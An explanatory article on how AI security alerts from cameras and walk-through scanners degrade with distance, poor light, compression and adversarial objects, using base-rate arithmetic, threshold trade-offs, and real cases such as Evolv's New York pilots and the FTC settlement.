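# How reliable AI security alerts are when sensor data is poor or deliberately manipulated

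## How does an AI security system turn sensor data into an alert?

An AI security system analyses the output of cameras, scanners or other sensors and sends alerts about possible threats. An alert is a message that a threat may be present, whether or not anyone has checked it. The system relies on a detector, a model trained on labelled examples of what it has to find. Organisations install these systems largely because they have far more video than their staff can watch. Dumitru and Spînu (2026) report in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* that more than one billion cameras are installed worldwide. They add that one operator in a traditional control room watches dozens of streams, and that the operator's attention drops after a fairly short time.

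AI security systems have four main uses, which rely on different sensors. Visible-weapon detection searches ordinary colour video for a gun or knife in someone's hand, so it cannot find a pistol under a coat. Checkpoint screening looks for hidden items, using X-ray machines for bags and metal detectors or radio-wave scanners for people. Perimeter systems guard fences and open ground with radar, vibration sensors and thermal cameras, which record heat and so work at night. Face watch-list systems compare faces on camera with stored photographs of wanted or banned people.

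The path from measurement to alert is broadly similar in all four. The easiest example to follow is a single camera frame of a person holding a pistol in a car park outside a school at dusk.

### From the lens to the detector

A camera loses some information before any software runs. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) lists motion blur, defocus, sensor noise and colour fringing among the faults that arise in the lens and sensor. At dusk, a long exposure collects more light but blurs a moving hand, while a short one keeps the hand sharp but leaves the image noisy.

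The camera then builds a picture from the raw measurements. Each point on a typical colour sensor records only red, green or blue, and the camera's processor estimates the two missing values from neighbouring points. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) describes this step as part of a chain that also replaces dead pixels with interpolated ones, suppresses noise and corrects colour. Many cameras also sharpen the picture, and *FreqAdapt* (2026) notes that sharpening can overshoot and leave artefacts at edges. The finished picture therefore contains values the sensor never measured, and noise suppression may have removed a faint edge of the gun.

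The system then compresses the video. Formats such as H.264 and H.265 save bandwidth by discarding fine detail and storing many frames as changes from other frames. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) compared these formats, using driving video, with MJPEG, which compresses each frame separately. The detector found fewer objects in the H.264 and H.265 video, and low-quality H.265 made bicycles nearly undetectable. Like a bicycle's tubes, a distant pistol is a thin shape, which suggests compression could also hurt weapon detection, though the results give no figure for that.

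Then the software shrinks the frame. Dumitru and Spînu's weapon detector takes an input of 640 by 640 pixels, a common size. If the camera records frames 1,920 pixels wide and its view is 20 metres across at the person's distance, a 20-centimetre pistol held side-on spans about 19 pixels in the original frame and about six after the frame shrinks to 640 pixels across. Some systems instead cut the frame into tiles and examine each at full size, which takes more computing. A busy computer may also skip frames. Dumitru and Spînu's system drops incoming frames when its processing queues fill up.

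### What the detector learns

The detector receives the shrunken frame and returns boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. It learns to do this in training, when software compares the model's answers with the correct ones and adjusts millions of internal weights to reduce the error. Dumitru and Spînu used 14,336 images containing 12,592 boxes around guns, knives and blunt objects. They also included pictures of phones, wallets, banknotes and cards without boxes, so that training would penalise labelling those objects as weapons. The model learns pixel patterns that separate weapons from everything else in the training images, but these need not be the patterns a person would use. The confidence score comes from the same weights, and there is no separate check on whether a new image resembles the training images. An unfamiliar object or a badly degraded view can therefore match a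 learned pattern strongly and produce a confident error.

Researchers disagree about how much of the pattern lies in the object itself. *Out-of-the-box* (2025) searched for small sets of pixels that were enough to produce a given detection. Some of those pixels fell outside the object's box in 62% of images for a model from YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors, and in 75% for Faster R-CNN, an older design. By contrast, Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Adversarial Objects*, found that their detector relied on pixels inside the box and was insensitive to the background. The models and methods differ, so both results may be right, and a buyer can't assume that a detector responds only to the gun.

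There is also a mathematical reason to expect misplaced confidence. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) analyzes classifiers built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into regions, and within each region its output is a linear function of the input. An input that moves far enough from the training data in almost any direction enters a region that extends forever. As it moves farther, the gap between the top class's score and the others keeps growing, and the confidence approaches 100%. Real pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so the theorem doesn't settle how confident a network will be about a dark frame.

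Lau and colleagues collected 7,934 images of ordinary, unmodified objects that detectors misclassified with high confidence. One strong detector's accuracy score was 74.5% lower on these images than on a standard test set. Because they chose images that detectors had failed on, the drop shows how bad such failures get, not how often they occur.

*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) calls a detector calibrated when its scores match its success rate, so that findings scored 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. According to the same survey, calibration often breaks when conditions change, making scores too high or too low. In *Ev-YOLO* (2026), a standard YOLO detector trained on one set of road images became substantially over-confident on two others. A score of 0.9 from the car park at dusk may therefore deserve much less trust than the same score at noon.

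A degraded frame can also produce no boxes. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) call this kind of breakdown silent failure in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*. The operator gets no alert whether the car park is empty or the lens is fogged, so the two look the same.

### From score to dispatch

The threshold determines which findings go any further. Dumitru and Spînu set theirs at 0.7 for weapons, so a pistol that scores 0.69 raises no alert. According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), developers usually choose the threshold that gives the best results on test data resembling the training data. Problems arise when they use the same threshold in a different place. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment by Oksuz and colleagues, who tuned thresholds on one collection of road images and tested the detector on another. At those thresholds, most of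 the detector's errors were missed objects.

The threshold can also depend on staffing. *VESSI* (2026) describes a newer design in which a vision-language model, which answers written questions about images, checks each frame against an officer's query. In the experiments, the cut-off was the score of the tenth most confident positive answer. This fixes the officer's workload, but the same frame might become an alert on a quiet day and not on a busy one. ZeroEyes, a US company that sells gun detection, says it prioritizes detection over limiting false positives because its analysts filter those out.

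Most video systems link findings across frames, typically by checking whether the boxes overlap, and raise an alert only if the finding persists. This step removes a glint that looks like a gun for a thirtieth of a second, but it may also remove a real gun that someone shows only briefly. Trackers can also swap two people's identities or keep following something that isn't there (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*). Dumitru and Spînu's system also suppresses repeat alarms for the same camera, event type and subject during a cooling-off period. This spares the operator repeated messages, but it could hide a second armed person if the software treats both people as the same subject.

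Face watch lists add a comparison step. The software turns each face into a list of numbers, 512 of them in Dumitru and Spînu's system, and measures its distance from the stored faces. With a distance limit of 1.0, their system identified 97% of test images of 96 enrolled people and accepted none of 4,069 strangers. With a stricter limit of 0.8, it identified only 83% in a threshold test. Their system controls access, so it raises the alarm when it doesn't recognise a face, and failing to recognise an enrolled person annoys an employee. A watch list raises the alarm when a face matches, so the same error lets a wanted person through.

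A person usually checks the alert before anyone calls the police. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes this process at Omnilert, whose software scans school camera footage for guns. Company staff review detections that pass the threshold and forward some to school security, who decide whether to involve police. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the district's trained safety staff validate or cancel each alert and notify police only of those they validate. Reviewers can remove false alerts, but they can also wrongly cancel true ones. They can't catch a gun that the detector scored below the threshold, because they don't receive that frame.

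Dispatch is the last step, and people can miscommunicate an alert at this stage. The Baltimore Banner reported that in October 2025, the principal of Kenwood High School in Maryland passed on an alert that safety staff had already cancelled.

Very few of the frames a system analyses lead to an alert. ZeroEyes' *Visual Firearm Detection* page lists more than seven trillion frames analysed and 4,659 customer notifications for 2026 up to 31 October, or roughly one notification per 1.5 billion frames. The company's figures don't include the number of guns that passed its cameras without an alert.

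### Counting the errors

A false alert is an alert with no real threat behind it. A missed alert is a real threat that produces no alert. The invented counts below show how the standard measures work for a system tested at two thresholds on 1,000 video clips, 100 of which show a gun.

| Threshold | Gun, alert | Gun, no alert | No gun, alert | No gun, no alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 45 | 855 |
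| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 9 | 891 |

At the lower threshold the detection rate, also called recall, is 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is 45 out of 900 harmless clips, or 5%. Precision, the share of alerts that are true, is 90 out of 135, or 67%. Raising the threshold cuts the false-positive rate to 1% and lifts precision to 89%, but the system now misses 30 guns instead of 10. (Guns appear in a tenth of these clips; where they are much rarer, the same two rates give far lower precision.)

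Filters that reduce false alerts can also make a detector miss many real events. Dumitru and Spînu added filters for confidence, size and colour to a fire and smoke detector and tested it on 4,306 still images. The filters cut false alerts from 19.4% to 8.9% of harmless images, but they also cut the detection rate from 89.7% to 53.6%. They were designed to work with later checks on video, so they perform worst on still images alone.

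Average precision (AP) summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds as the area under the curve of precision plotted against detection rate. In detector research, a finding counts as correct only if its box also fits, meaning that the area shared by the predicted and true boxes, divided by the total area they cover, reaches a minimum, often 0.5. Dumitru and Spînu's weapon detector scored 94.3% AP at that minimum and 69.6% averaged over stricter ones. The 94.3% figure matters more for alerts, because a guard doesn't need a perfectly drawn box.

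AP is useful for comparing models, but a site runs at one threshold, and AP doesn't give the detection rate at that threshold. Papers on detectors also tend to omit the false-positive rate, because an image has no fixed number of "harmless boxes" to divide by. A security buyer needs the number of false alerts per clip, per camera or per day. Dumitru and Spînu report 94.3% precision and a 90.2% detection rate for weapons on 2,191 unseen images from the same two public collections that supplied the training data. Those figures describe boxes in still images, before the 0.7 filter and the multi-frame check, so they don't measure how well the whole system performs. The system could miss more guns because detections must pass those two extra steps, or fewer because the detector gets many chances to spot a gun that is in view for several seconds.

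### Degraded input and adversarial objects

Degraded input and adversarial objects can both cause these errors. Degraded input is sensor data made worse by distance, darkness, weather, blur, compression, obstruction or a fault, without anyone trying to fool the detector. An adversarial object is a physical item, such as a printed patch or a patterned shirt, with a pattern or shape computed to make the detector err. It can hide the person wearing it, or create what Dela Cruz and colleagues call ghost objects, which flood operators with false alerts.

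Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, stated the difference mathematically for image classifiers. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ an image and $y$ its correct label. For ordinary corruptions $c$, such as fog or noise, drawn from a set $C$ according to how often they occur, the measure is an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[P(f(c(x)) = y)\right]$$

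For an adversary who may add any change $\delta$ smaller than a budget $b$, it is a minimum:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| < b} P(f(x + \delta) = y)$$

A patch breaks the "small change" condition, since it may alter its own area as much as it likes, but the minimum remains.

A detector with a high average detection rate can still miss a particular intruder every time. If a person detector fails on exactly one of 1,000 shirt patterns, it finds the wearer 99.9% of the time when tested on shirts at random. But an intruder, unlike fog, can search for the one bad pattern and wear it on every visit, which makes the detection rate for that intruder zero. This is why NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives testing against worst-case adversaries as the main reason to study attackers with full knowledge of the model. European law also separates faults from deliberate attacks. On the European Commission's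 *Article 15* page on the AI Act, paragraph 4 covers errors and faults, and paragraph 5 covers inputs designed to cause a mistake.

Some people try to evade a system deliberately without computing an attack, for example by waiting for dark or spraying paint on a lens. NIST describes a similar case from another field, involving a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain and identified 100 as adversarial. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no optimisation. An opponent of a camera system can likewise pick the worst of the site's ordinary conditions. The system's average performance across those conditions is then no longer a safe guide, even to how it handles degraded input.

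## Why can most alerts be false when the detector is accurate?

In the invented test above, one in ten clips showed a gun. Guns are far rarer at the door of a school or a station, and that is enough to make nearly every alert false even when the detector makes few mistakes. So many unarmed people pass through that even a small error rate produces far more false alerts than real ones. The same arithmetic applies to cameras, scanners and face watch lists.

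### The base-rate calculation

Suppose $N$ people pass a detector in a day. Let $p$ be the base rate (the share of them who are a real threat), $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate. There are $Np$ threats, and the detector alerts on $Npd$ of them. There are $N(1-p)$ harmless people, and it alerts on $N(1-p)f$ of those. Precision is true alerts divided by all alerts, and $N$ cancels:

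$$\text{precision} = \frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

If a station has 100,000 people a day, one of them armed, a detector with $d$ = 95% and $f$ = 0.1% raises an average of 0.95 true alerts a day and about 100 false ones (99,999 × 0.001). Precision is 0.95 out of 100.95, or 0.94%. Even a perfect detection rate would raise it only to 0.99%. Precision here depends mainly on $f$, because 99,999 people can trigger a false alert and only one can trigger a true alert.

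For half the alerts to be true, $pd$ must equal $(1-p)f$. In the example, that gives $f$ = 0.95/99,999, or about one false alert per 105,000 harmless people. The detector would have to cut its false alerts by a factor of about 105.

The alerts in this example are still informative. An alert raises the chance that a given passenger is armed from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 106, which justifies searching a bag but hardly justifies drawing a gun. The absence of an alert is less informative than it seems. It lowers the chance to about 1 in 2 million, but the chance was already so low that, even with the machine switched off, an operator could truthfully report that over 99.99% of cleared passengers were unarmed.

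Security engineers took this argument from computer intrusion detection, where software searches activity logs for break-ins. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to an imaginary small office network. The network produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so $p$ is 2 in 100,000. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, precision is 66% if the detection rate is perfect and 58% if it is a more realistic 70%. If the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision falls to about 2% even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor for such a system, and expected the problem to grow because faster computers would produce more records without a matching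 rise in attacks. Adding cameras has the same effect if harmless footage increases proportionally more than footage of threats.

The number of false alerts also depends on whether $f$ is measured per frame, per person or per some other unit. *Automated Detection of Firearms and Knives in a CCTV Image* (2016) describes a gun detector that correctly raised no alert on 99.32% of the frames in a video without a gun. The video had 7,920 frames, so the detector raised roughly 50 false alerts. At 25 frames a second, that would be about one every six seconds for five minutes. The researchers judged the system unusable in that form. If the same 0.68% false-positive rate were per person, it would mean one false alert for every 147 people.

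The base-rate problem tends not to show up in trials, because researchers need many threats to measure how well a detector works. *MIC* (2023) reports a field trial of a microwave scanner on 550 volunteers, of whom 189 carried a weapon or an explosive belt (a base rate of 34%). The scanner detected 93% of the threats. If its false-positive rate were 5%, which is an assumption, about nine in ten alerts in the trial would be true. With the same two rates at the station, one alert in 5,400 would be true.

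### Where should the threshold go?

Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but can also make the detector miss more real threats. Engineers show this trade-off with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the detector never alerts, to the top right, where it is so low that the detector alerts on everyone. A good detector's curve climbs steeply at first, because the highest scores belong mostly to real threats, and then flattens as each further threat found brings more and more false alerts. Changing the threshold only moves the system along its curve, so a better detector or better input is needed to raise the curve itself.

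When threats are rare, a detector is useful only if its false-alarm rate $f$ is very low, near the left edge of the graph. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, more than half of alerts are false whenever $f$ exceeds 0.001%. Axelsson doubted that intrusion detectors could reach a rate that low while still catching even 50% to 70% of attacks.

Precision alone shouldn't set the threshold, though, because the two errors don't cost the same. Let $C_m$ be the cost of a missed alert and $C_f$ the cost of a false one. The expected cost per person is

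$$p(1-d)C_m + (1-p)fC_f$$

Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as the gain in $d$ divided by the rise in $f$ exceeds $(1-p)C_f / (pC_m)$. In the invented test, lowering it from 0.8 to 0.5 added 20 detected guns and 36 false alerts, or fewer than two false alerts per extra gun. At the station, the same rise in $d$ and $f$ would add 0.2 detected guns and 4,000 false alerts a day, or 20,000 false alerts per extra gun. The lower threshold makes sense there only if missing a gun is at least 20,000 times as bad as a false alert.

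That may well be true if a false alert means a guard glances into a bag for ten seconds, since 20,000 glances take about 56 hours. It is much harder to defend if each alert brings armed officers. In October 2025, police handcuffed a Maryland student after a detector mistook a crumpled Doritos bag for a possible gun (Blad, 2026, *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety*). Two sites with the same detector and crowd can therefore reasonably choose different thresholds if they respond to alerts differently.

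The formula also treats every false alert as equally harmful, when in practice each one makes staff a little less likely to act on the next. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless. In the later journal version of his article, reproduced in part in Beznosov's lecture slides *Intrusion Detection* (2012), Axelsson argues that most operators would have lost all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. A footnote in Axelsson's 1999 paper repeats the security folklore that the time to beat a burglar alarm is during the working day, when false alarms have made the staff lax. A low threshold can therefore cause missed threats too, because staff may ignore the alert when the detector does find a gun.

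### What happens when the input changes?

A threshold gives the expected error rates only while scores are distributed as they were when someone chose it. In a simple model, harmless people's raw scores form a bell curve, and armed people's scores form another of the same width but with a higher average. A threshold 3.09 standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above the harmless average gives a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the armed average is 4.73 standard deviations above the harmless one, the detection rate is 95%, as at the station. Degraded input can move either curve.

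| Condition | Detection rate | False alerts per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 95% | 100 |
| All scores fall by one unit | 74% | 2 |
| Armed scores fall by one unit, harmless scores rise by one | 74% | 1,830 |
| The same, with the threshold raised to restore the old number of false alerts | 36% | 100 |

The second row could describe fog or darkness that makes everything look less like a gun. There are fewer alerts and precision rises from under 1% to about 26%, so the system seems to have improved by every measure the operator can see, but it now misses 26% of guns instead of 5%. Lowering the threshold by one unit would restore both original rates, though somebody would first have to notice the shift. The missed objects in Oksuz and colleagues' road-image experiment fit this pattern.

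In the third row the two groups have moved closer together, as they might if noise created gun-like shapes and also broke up the outlines of real guns. The operator will certainly notice the 1,830 false alerts. Raising the threshold stops most of them, but the system then finds barely a third of the guns. No threshold restores both original rates at once, because the input no longer contains enough information to separate the groups that well.

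### Evolv's scanners

Evolv Technology's walk-through scanners provide real figures for much of this. The Evolv Express uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects that people carry, according to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024). Customers choose a sensitivity level from A to G. Higher sensitivity produces more alerts, as a lower threshold would.

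Evolv (2026) published alert rates for one school in a brief for customers. In 2024 the school ran a first-generation Express at level D, and about 5% of people set it off, even though students passed their laptops around the scanner. The next school year, the school installed a second-generation Express and sent bags through a separate X-ray machine. The table shows alert rates for the Express alone. Rates for levels the school didn't run continuously are marked as Evolv's estimates.

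| Sensitivity level | Express only | Express, with bags X-rayed separately |
|---|---|---|
| D | 5% | 1% (estimate) |
| E | 27% (estimate) | 2% |
| F | 43% (estimate) | 6% |
| G | 60% (estimate) | 16% (estimate) |

The table shows the effect of the threshold down each column and of the input across each row. Clutter in a bag isn't a sensor fault, but it raises harmless scores just as noise might. The comparison is imperfect because the school changed scanner generation at the same time, and the right-hand column leaves out the X-ray machine's own alerts. In the same brief, Evolv says false alerts on cluttered bags are evidence that the system is looking for weapons, but this evidence is weak because a machine that alerted at random would produce them too.

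Weather may also matter. *Stand By Me*, a study by the advocacy group S.T.O.P., describes how the group and the security research firm IPVM watched Evolv scanners at five large New York attractions. The scanners flagged one visitor in four, and up to 54% on rainy days. Umbrellas are a likely cause, because Evolv lists them among the dense metal objects that can trigger alerts. The study counts all these alerts as false. That is a fair guess because so few visitors carry weapons, but it isn't certain, because the study also found that operators routinely ignored alarms or made only a cursory check.

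### The New York pilots

In the summer of 2024, New York police tried Evolv scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days. ABC News reported in *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* that the 2,749 scans produced 118 false positives and found 12 knives but no guns. If every knife came from an alert, 12 of the 130 alerts were correct, a precision of 9.2%. That is an upper estimate, because police declined to say whether the knives were illegal blades or permitted tools, and precision would be zero if all 12 were legal. A Legal Aid Society attorney told CBS News, in *NYC's subway weapons scanning pilot program "objectively a failure," critics say*, that the absence of arrests suggested they were.

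The false-positive rate of about 4.3% is the more useful result. At that rate, screening four million riders a day would produce about 172,000 false alerts. Evolv's chief executive at the time, Peter George, had told investors months before the pilot that subways were not a good use for the product.

The pilot can't reveal the miss rate. On the same assumption about the knives, 2,619 scans raised no alert, and police reported no searches of those riders. A rider with an undetected gun would be counted as a clear scan, so the pilot could have found no guns because riders carried none or because the scanners missed several. The police statement also omitted how many riders refused a scan, and anyone armed had a reason to refuse. City officials told CBS News that the pilot had deterred criminals, and police noted that there were no shootings at the stations with scanners. But shootings are so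 rare that 20 stations would probably have had none in 30 days even without scanners.

An earlier pilot at Jacobi Medical Center in the Bronx was much larger. Hell Gate's *NYC Has Tried AI Weapons Scanners Before* (2024) draws on records from seven months of 2022, when 194,000 people passed through the scanners and set off just over 50,000 alarms. About 43,800 of those were false positives in the hospital's count. Law enforcement officers, presumably carrying their service weapons, set off another 7,027. Only 295 came from anyone else with a gun, a knife or another potential threat, and 24 of those involved guns.

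Precision at Jacobi, the share of alarms that were correct, depends on whether officers' pistols count as correct detections. If they do, precision was about 14%. If only real threats count, it was about 0.6%, or one alarm in 173. Weapons were not especially rare there, since at least one visitor in 660 carried one, but the false-positive rate was around 25%, so false alarms far outnumbered real threats. At the subway pilot's false-positive rate of 4.3%, the same 295 finds would have come with about 8,300 false alerts, and precision would still have been only 3.4%.

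### The missed knife and the FTC case

The miss that drew the most attention happened at Proctor High School in Utica, New York, on 31 October 2022. The Intercept (2023) reported that a 17-year-old walked through an Evolv scanner without setting it off, took a hunting-style knife from a backpack and stabbed another student repeatedly. The district had spent $4 million on scanners for 13 schools.

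The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, included the stabbing in a case it brought against Evolv in November 2024. The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely advertised that Express would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. According to the agency, school officials raised the sensitivity after a scanner missed the seven-inch knife, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. Gizmodo, citing the court filing, reports that this was double the earlier rate. It also reports that scanners missed an off-duty police officer's gun but alerted on a student's lunchbox.

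"False alarm rate" could mean the share of students who set off a false alert or the share of alerts that were false. The first meaning is the plausible one, because the second would imply that half the alerts uncovered real weapons. The first also matches Evolv's own estimates of 43% and 60% at the two highest levels. If so, the scanners were already stopping about a quarter of harmless students when the knife got through.

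Evolv disagreed with the allegations and settled without admitting wrongdoing. The court order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars unsupported performance claims and allowed some school customers to cancel their contracts. Mike Ellenbogen, then Evolv's interim chief executive, told the BBC that the inquiry concerned past marketing language and that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". The case was about advertising, but the complaint, as Ferguson summarised it, also alleged that Express failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average sensitivity, which is a matter of effectiveness. No court ruled on that allegation.

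Tests with known weapons give a better estimate of the miss rate than incidents do. In 2021 a university sports-security centre tested Express at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* reports that the scanner detected most guns but missed two very small handguns on two passes, and detected only 58% of knives. Evolv withheld the 52-page report containing these results but released a shorter one. IPVM, which obtained the longer version, says the evaluators used one of the highest sensitivity settings and still found that the system could not detect every knife. Utica's superintendent told the BBC that the scanner "truly does not find knives". That is too strong, since the scanner found 139 knives at Jacobi, but a detection rate near 58% makes the failure at Proctor unsurprising.

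### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent figures come mostly from the company and give the clear rate, the share of people who pass through without an alert. At a school in Spartanburg, South Carolina, with about 3,100 students a day, Evolv reports an average clear rate of 90.7%, which leaves about 290 alerts a day. If one student brought a gun once in a 180-day school year and the scanner caught it, that would be one true alert in roughly 52,000. MondoStadia's *Bank of America Stadium Reports Efficient Game-Day Operations Using Evolv Technology* (2026) cites Evolv data showing a 93% clear rate over four years at the stadium, or 3,500 alerts for a crowd of 50,000. Both sites had alerts for a far smaller share of people than Jacobi did. But clear rates can't show whether the detector got better, because a customer can raise them by turning the sensitivity down, as school-safety consultant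 Kenneth Trump warned in Blad's article.

KLIF's *Gun Found At McKinney High* (November 2026) reported that police had charged a Texas student after an Evolv scanner detected a firearm. Such cases show that the scanners find some guns, but not how many they miss.

Some districts value the scanners as a deterrent. Utah's Granite School District called them an effective one and told KSL, in *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*, that weapons on campus had dropped after it installed them. The scanners could deter students even with poor precision, since a student deciding whether to bring a knife doesn't know the detection rate. But the number of weapons found would also fall if students had learned what gets through, so the district would need a separate measure, such as anonymous student surveys, to distinguish the two explanations. Blad reports that Evolv offered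 65 districts a way out of their contracts after the settlement, and five took it.

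## What do distance, poor light and blocked views do to camera detection?

Cameras have to detect a gun from across a car park or a cafeteria, where it may be small, blurred or half hidden, while walk-through scanners examine people one at a time and at close range. The effect of distance is the easiest of these problems to predict, because simple geometry gives the number of pixels the gun will occupy.

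### How many pixels does a gun occupy?

Let $P$ be the width of the picture in pixels, $W$ the width of the scene at the person's distance and $s$ the length of the object. The object then spans

$$n = \frac{Ps}{W}, \qquad W = 2D\tan(\theta/2)$$

pixels, where $D$ is the distance and $\theta$ the lens's angle of view. The 20-metre view of the car park has 96 pixels per metre in the full 1,920-pixel picture and 32 after shrinking, which is why the pistol, seen side-on, falls from about 19 pixels to six. With a 90-degree lens, the view is already that wide 10 metres from the camera. Doubling the distance halves the gun's length in pixels and quarters its area.

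Six pixels is also the favourable case, because a pistol pointed at the camera is only about 3 centimetres wide, or one pixel after the picture is shrunk. Many YOLO detectors divide the picture into cells at least 8 pixels across, so a single cell can contain the whole gun along with part of the hand and sleeve.

Security planners describe image detail with the same measure. *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2025), the current edition of the international standard IEC 62676-4, replaced six classes of pixel density with seven: overview (20 pixels per metre), outline (40), discern (80), perceive (125), characterise (250), validate (500) and scrutinise (1,500). The table applies these classes to a 1,920-pixel camera.

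| Width of view | Pistol in the full picture | Class | Pistol after shrinking to 640 pixels | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 10 pixels | outline | 3 pixels | below overview |
| 20 m | 19 pixels | discern | 6 pixels | overview |
| 10 m | 38 pixels | perceive | 13 pixels | outline |
| 3 m | 128 pixels | validate | 43 pixels | perceive |

In the 20-metre view, a guard would have a "discern" picture, which is enough to tell a person from an animal. The detector gets an "overview" picture, which is enough to tell whether an object is moving, according to *Pixel density based on IEC 62676-4:2025* (2025), a guide from the camera maker Axis. Axis adds that the classes apply to human viewers and that other definitions apply to software, so the classes can't establish that a detector will fail at 32 pixels per metre. They do show how much detail is lost when pictures are shrunk, which can leave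 a detector working with pictures two classes below the one the camera meets.

### How noise, blur and weather change the picture

Pixel count limits how much detail a camera can record, and poor conditions reduce that detail further. In the dark, the main problem is noise. A sensor counts particles of light, and the random variation in the count is roughly the square root of the count. If a pixel collects 10,000 particles, the variation is about 1%, and if it collects 100, the variation is about 10%. A black pistol that is 5% darker than the jacket behind it stands out in the first case but disappears into the noise in the second. Noise can also create small dark clumps, which may look like solid objects once the camera smooths them.

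A longer exposure collects more light but increases motion blur. A hand moving at 2 metres a second travels 8 centimetres during an exposure of 1/25 of a second, which smears a 19-pixel pistol over about eight extra pixels. At 1/200 of a second the smear is only one pixel, but the sensor collects an eighth of the light. Blur removes the sharp corners that distinguish a pistol from a phone, and it can make a phone look longer and more like a barrel.

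Compression then discards fine detail, and *COD10K-C* (2026), a test of models that find camouflaged objects, notes that compression also leaves jagged edges. Those edges can break up a gun's outline or make a harmless object appear to have straight lines. Compression also makes the other faults worse. Some cameras send a fixed number of bits per second whatever is in the scene, so noise and movement leave fewer bits for the gun.

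Glare drives pixels to their maximum value. Every surface brighter than that level gets the same number, so later processing cannot recover the lost detail. Many cameras also respond to a bright background by darkening the whole picture, which turns a person in a doorway into a silhouette and hides a pistol held in front of the chest. A reflection from a phone or a belt buckle can look like a gun's metal.

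Rain adds thin bright streaks that cut across real edges and create false ones. A drop on the lens blurs one part of every frame until it dries. Fog lowers contrast, and more so with distance. If visibility $V$ is the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, the contrast left at distance $D$ is about $e^{-3D/V}$. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, 55% of the contrast remains at 20 metres and 22% at 50 metres. Fog mostly hides things, so it is more likely to cause a missed alert than a false one.

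### Tests on corrupted images

Researchers measure these effects by using software to corrupt clean pictures and running the same detector on both versions. *COD10K-C* scored four models by how well the region they marked overlapped the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. All four kept about 97% of their clean score in artificial fog, which the study attributes to fog leaving shapes intact. SINet-v2, one of the four, fell from 0.734 to 0.632 in rain and to 0.566 with noise. Motion blur lowered the score of another model, ZoomNet, by about a quarter. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) similarly found that models trained on a large general collection of photographs performed well under changes in brightness and mild blur, but less well under noise and strong blur, which remove detail.

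The good fog results shouldn't be taken as reassurance about cameras that cover a distant fence. An object that starts with plenty of pixels and contrast can lose some contrast and still be detected, but a faint six-pixel pistol can't.

*OD-VIRAT* (2025) comes closer to security work because it uses surveillance video. The researchers tested detectors on clean frames and on frames with noise, motion blur, snow or a rubber-like stretching of the picture, and averaged the results for the degraded frames over five levels of severity. The table gives average precision, averaged over several standards for how closely a detector's box must fit the object.

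| Detector | All objects, clean | All objects, corrupted | Small objects, clean | Small objects, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR (two-stage) | 75.0% | 49.0% | 64.9% | 30.7% |
| RetinaNet (largest version) | 70.8% | 44.8% | 59.4% | 36.5% |
| RTMDet Large | 59.2% | 47.0% | 30.8% | 23.6% |
| YOLOX Large | 52.9% | 41.1% | 36.1% | 28.9% |

The detector that scored best on clean frames lost more than half its score for small objects when frames were corrupted, while its score for large objects fell only from 97.5% to 87.0%. Corruption also changes how the detectors rank. RetinaNet beats RTMDet by more than 11 points on clean frames but loses to it on corrupted ones, and on small corrupted objects RetinaNet beats the overall winner. A buyer who chooses a detector by its score on clean frames may pick the wrong one for a dim site.

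Average precision doesn't show whether the extra errors are missed objects or false findings, so an operator can't use it to decide which way to move the threshold. The artificial corruption in these tests can also be harsher than everyday conditions. In extended tests for their work on silent failure, Becker and colleagues found that four recent detectors lost accuracy steadily as corruption grew, and that corruptions designed to test robustness generally did more damage than those designed to imitate ordinary losses of picture quality.

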